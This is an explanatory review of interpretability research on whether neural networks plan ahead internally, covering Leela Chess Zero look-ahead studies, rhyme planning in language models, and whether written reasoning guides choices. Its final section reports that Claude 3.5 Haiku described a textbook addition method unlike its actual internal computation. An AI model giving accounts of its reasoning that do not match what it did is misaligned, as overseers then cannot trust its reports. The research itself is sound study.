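Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. To find out whether the network itself looks ahead, researchers switch the search off. The network takes in a single position, passes it once through 15 layers, and outputs a probability for every legal move. It has no simulator and no memory of its earlier calculations, so any look-ahead has to happen within that one pass. Even without search, a slightly smaller version of the network earned ratings above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

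Looking ahead would help Leela's network with the task it was trained on. Like AlphaZero's network, it learned to predict how a tree search had divided its visits among the moves, though the searches used an earlier network. If a knight sacrifice led to checkmate two moves later, the search would have spent most of its visits on the sacrifice, and the network had to predict this from the current board alone. It could do so by working out what follows the sacrifice, or by learning what good sacrifices usually look like.

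The Sokoban agent learned only from rewards, whereas Leela learned from the results of searches that used the rules of chess. Leela's look-ahead is therefore weak evidence that rewards alone would produce look-ahead. The kind of training may well matter. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) studied networks that construct short round trips. Two that had learned from rewards swept around the map in a fixed pattern, while one that had learned from solved examples encoded several of its future stops and used them to choose its next stop. The networks also differed in design, so training may not explain the contrast.

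### The square of the third move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for positions that Leela would struggle to solve by rules of thumb. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave at least 50 per cent probability to every move that the player had to find, and a much smaller chess network gave none of those moves more than 10 per cent. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

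In one position, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate, which is the third move counting both players. Leela is a transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that if Leela looks ahead, it stores information about the rook's move in the activations for h4. Leela's final stage scores a move using only the squares where the move starts and ends, so it seemed plausible that earlier layers would treat future moves the same way.

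They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that ruined the winning move but barely affected the small network's choice. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered board into the run on the original. If this made Leela less likely to choose the winning move, the original activations for that square must have held information that Leela needed.

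In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the last layers, the square where the first move ends (g6 in the example) mattered most, because the final stage reads the first move from there. In the middle layers, the square where the third move ends became unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. (Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing the move to the chance of not choosing it.) Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, which averaged 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

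For the rook's move to influence the knight's, information has to get from h4 to g6. A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads. Leela has 360 of them, and each uses 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights to set how much every square receives from every other. Jenner and colleagues singled out one head in layer 12 and set just one of its weights to zero, the one that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

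Other heads seem to help work out what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. They then blocked the heads for the piece due to arrive on the third move's square (the rook heads in the example) from carrying information out of that square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles whose solutions continued beyond the third move, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. This is the best evidence that Leela predicts consequences, because the network appears to use information about what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

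Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that compares the activations of two squares. Given the square of the first move, it identified the square of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15 per cent on an untrained copy of Leela. Such high accuracy is possible only because the puzzles have nearly forced solutions that Leela finds. As with the Sokoban probes, the baseline is weak, so the interventions are stronger evidence than the probe results.

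However, all the effects were stronger in the 83 per cent of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined, so that head may be specialised for sacrifices.

### One line or several?

Jenner and colleagues examined only the moves of the correct solution, and they note that they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. A network could learn that a certain arrangement of knight, rook and king usually allows a winning sacrifice, and the square where the rook will land could be part of the pattern it recognises. It would then represent a future move without considering any alternative to the sacrifice.

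In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether Leela represents a second line of play, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each with its own follow-up. Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move, so Leela seems to represent later moves in both lines.

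This is closer to comparing possible lines of play, but Leela may not evaluate how well each line turns out. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100 per cent, so anything that lowers the probability of one move raises the probability of the others. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves in longer puzzles, though the seventh was faint. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

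Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network, BT4. They broke its computation down into features, which are patterns of activation that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "square that an enemy rook defends". For each of the network's two most probable moves in a position, they selected the 100 features that most influenced that move's probability. On average, the two sets shared only 7 per cent of their combined features, and less than 2 per cent when the network strongly preferred one move. BT4 thus seems to process its candidate moves largely in parallel. Its design encourages this, because the final stage scores each move from that move's start and end squares.

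### Solutions that the last layers discard

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied what happens to a solution after Leela has found it. They applied the logit lens to the same network that Jenner and colleagues studied. This method passes the activations from an intermediate layer directly to the network's final stage, skipping the layers in between, and shows which move the network would choose at that point.

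In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in an intermediate layer but lost that rank in a later one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. They included a forgotten puzzle only if Leela found the rest of the solution after the correct first move was played. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

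The signs of look-ahead were still there. The square of the third move was again unusually important in the middle layers. The log odds of the winning move again fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles when the single weight in layer 12 was set to zero. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

In 63 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move ranked first until the last part of the final layer. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela played a quiet move instead in 68 per cent. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used formulas from the chess engine Stockfish that score factors such as king safety and threats. They found that the later layers shifted probability towards moves that protect Leela's own king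 and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then steered the network the other way, changing activations in its second-last layer so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

This doesn't prove that the steering only released answers that Leela had already worked out. Most of the solutions are attacks or sacrifices, so making the network play more aggressively should help even when it has not found the answer. In the general set, steering solved 34 per cent of the puzzles in which no layer had chosen the right move, but it solved 62 per cent of the forgotten ones, which suggests that both effects are real.

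Look-ahead may also not be the only reason the middle layers rank the winning move highly. Sandmann and colleagues took forgotten puzzles that showed clear signs of look-ahead and in which the winning move still ranked first in the second-last layer, then removed the single weight in layer 12. The move lost first place in only 30 per cent of these puzzles. Other heads may carry the same information, or the move may simply look attractive without look-ahead.

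When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93 per cent of its visits on average, so the errors did not come from the training target. Had these positions come up in training, the network would have learned to play the right move. It probably learned a preference for safety that works in ordinary games but leads to the wrong move in these puzzles. The last layer still makes Leela much stronger overall. In a tournament, the full network had a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 for a version that played the second-last layer's choices.

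Leela's network also estimates who will win from a position. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move it chose. A search one move ahead that compared these two positions would therefore usually have corrected the mistake.

Lin and colleagues found a similar mistake in BT4. White's queen could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave this move a probability of 29 per cent and a pawn capture 36 per cent. When they removed the feature that marked White's pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91 per cent. They attribute the error to too much weight on defence, though this example is a single position.

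So a network may not follow a plan found inside it. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the weight in layer 12 reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The look-ahead did influence the output, as Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires, but something else influenced it more. Anyone who read the winning move from the second-last layer and predicted that Leela would play it would have been wrong. To predict an agent's behaviour from its plans, researchers also need to know what can override them. A wrong move also doesn't show that the network was unable to find the right one.

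### Planning a rhyme

Language models learn mostly by predicting text, before any reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning agents. But they face a similar problem. A model writes one word at a time and can't go back, so a word it chooses now can rule out a good ending.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, suggesting that it considered possible rhymes in advance rather than looking for one only at the end.

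The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a different line ending in "green", even though this doesn't rhyme. These changes worked only when made at the line break. Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. The planned word also affected the words before it: the "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

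This is good evidence that the model chose the line's last word in advance and wrote the line to end on it. Two candidate words were active at once, so it may have compared them, but nobody has shown that it predicted how good each resulting line would be. It may not plan every poem. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their methods give a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

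*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) bases a definition of latent planning on this result. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word later and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit. Reading a future word from the activations isn't enough to show this, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning.

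Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test looks only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant" but "a" before "bookkeeper". They tested five Qwen-3 models. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that called for it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching such features off made it worse at choosing "an". Making such features five times stronger helped models that had chosen the wrong article, including the middle-sized ones, so the middle-sized models also seem to have the beginnings of this mechanism.

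The same models planned much less in couplets. They often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom shaped the line to fit it. Therefore, not every model that can rhyme behaves as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

### Readable rhymes that do nothing

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe placed a word or more into the second line. On this evidence alone, all three models would seem to plan.

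Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. These two models changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the last word of the first line. They apparently attend to that word when they generate the rhyme, and don't use the copy of the information at the line break.

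In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. The 63 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of couplets. Since any word with the new rhyme counted as a success, the experiment shows that the model carries a rhyming sound forward, but not that it has already chosen a word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done.

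Another problem with longer texts is that what a model has already written may reveal what comes next. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict the type of each coming event, such as a change in a relationship. The probes beat simple guessing for at least four events ahead, but their clear advantage over predictors that saw only the text so far was limited to the next event. The researchers also tried steering two of the models with what the probes had learned. This changed the share of social events in OLMo but did not work in Gemma, whose future events had been the easiest to predict.

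### Written reasoning

Many language models can also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or act. Unlike a plan in the activations, a written plan can be read without guessing where it is or training a probe. The text can also be part of the planning process, because the model reads what it has written as it continues. Suppose an agent writes that restarting a server would lose data and that editing a settings file would not, and then edits the file. If the text guided its choice, the agent formed two options, predicted their results and acted on the comparison, which is planning by Bush and colleagues' definition.

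A model's written reasoning may not have guided its choice. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the sum is near 92, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic through a separate process.

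In that case the model wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have affected the answer. Reasoning written before an action is more likely to affect it, but Lindsey and colleagues also report examples where such reasoning doesn't match the model's internal computation.

Researchers can test a written plan by rewriting it. In the server example, they could change the text to say that editing the settings file would lose data and that restarting would be safe. If the agent then restarts the server, the written prediction probably guided its choice. If it edits the file anyway, something else determined the choice, perhaps a plan in its activations.
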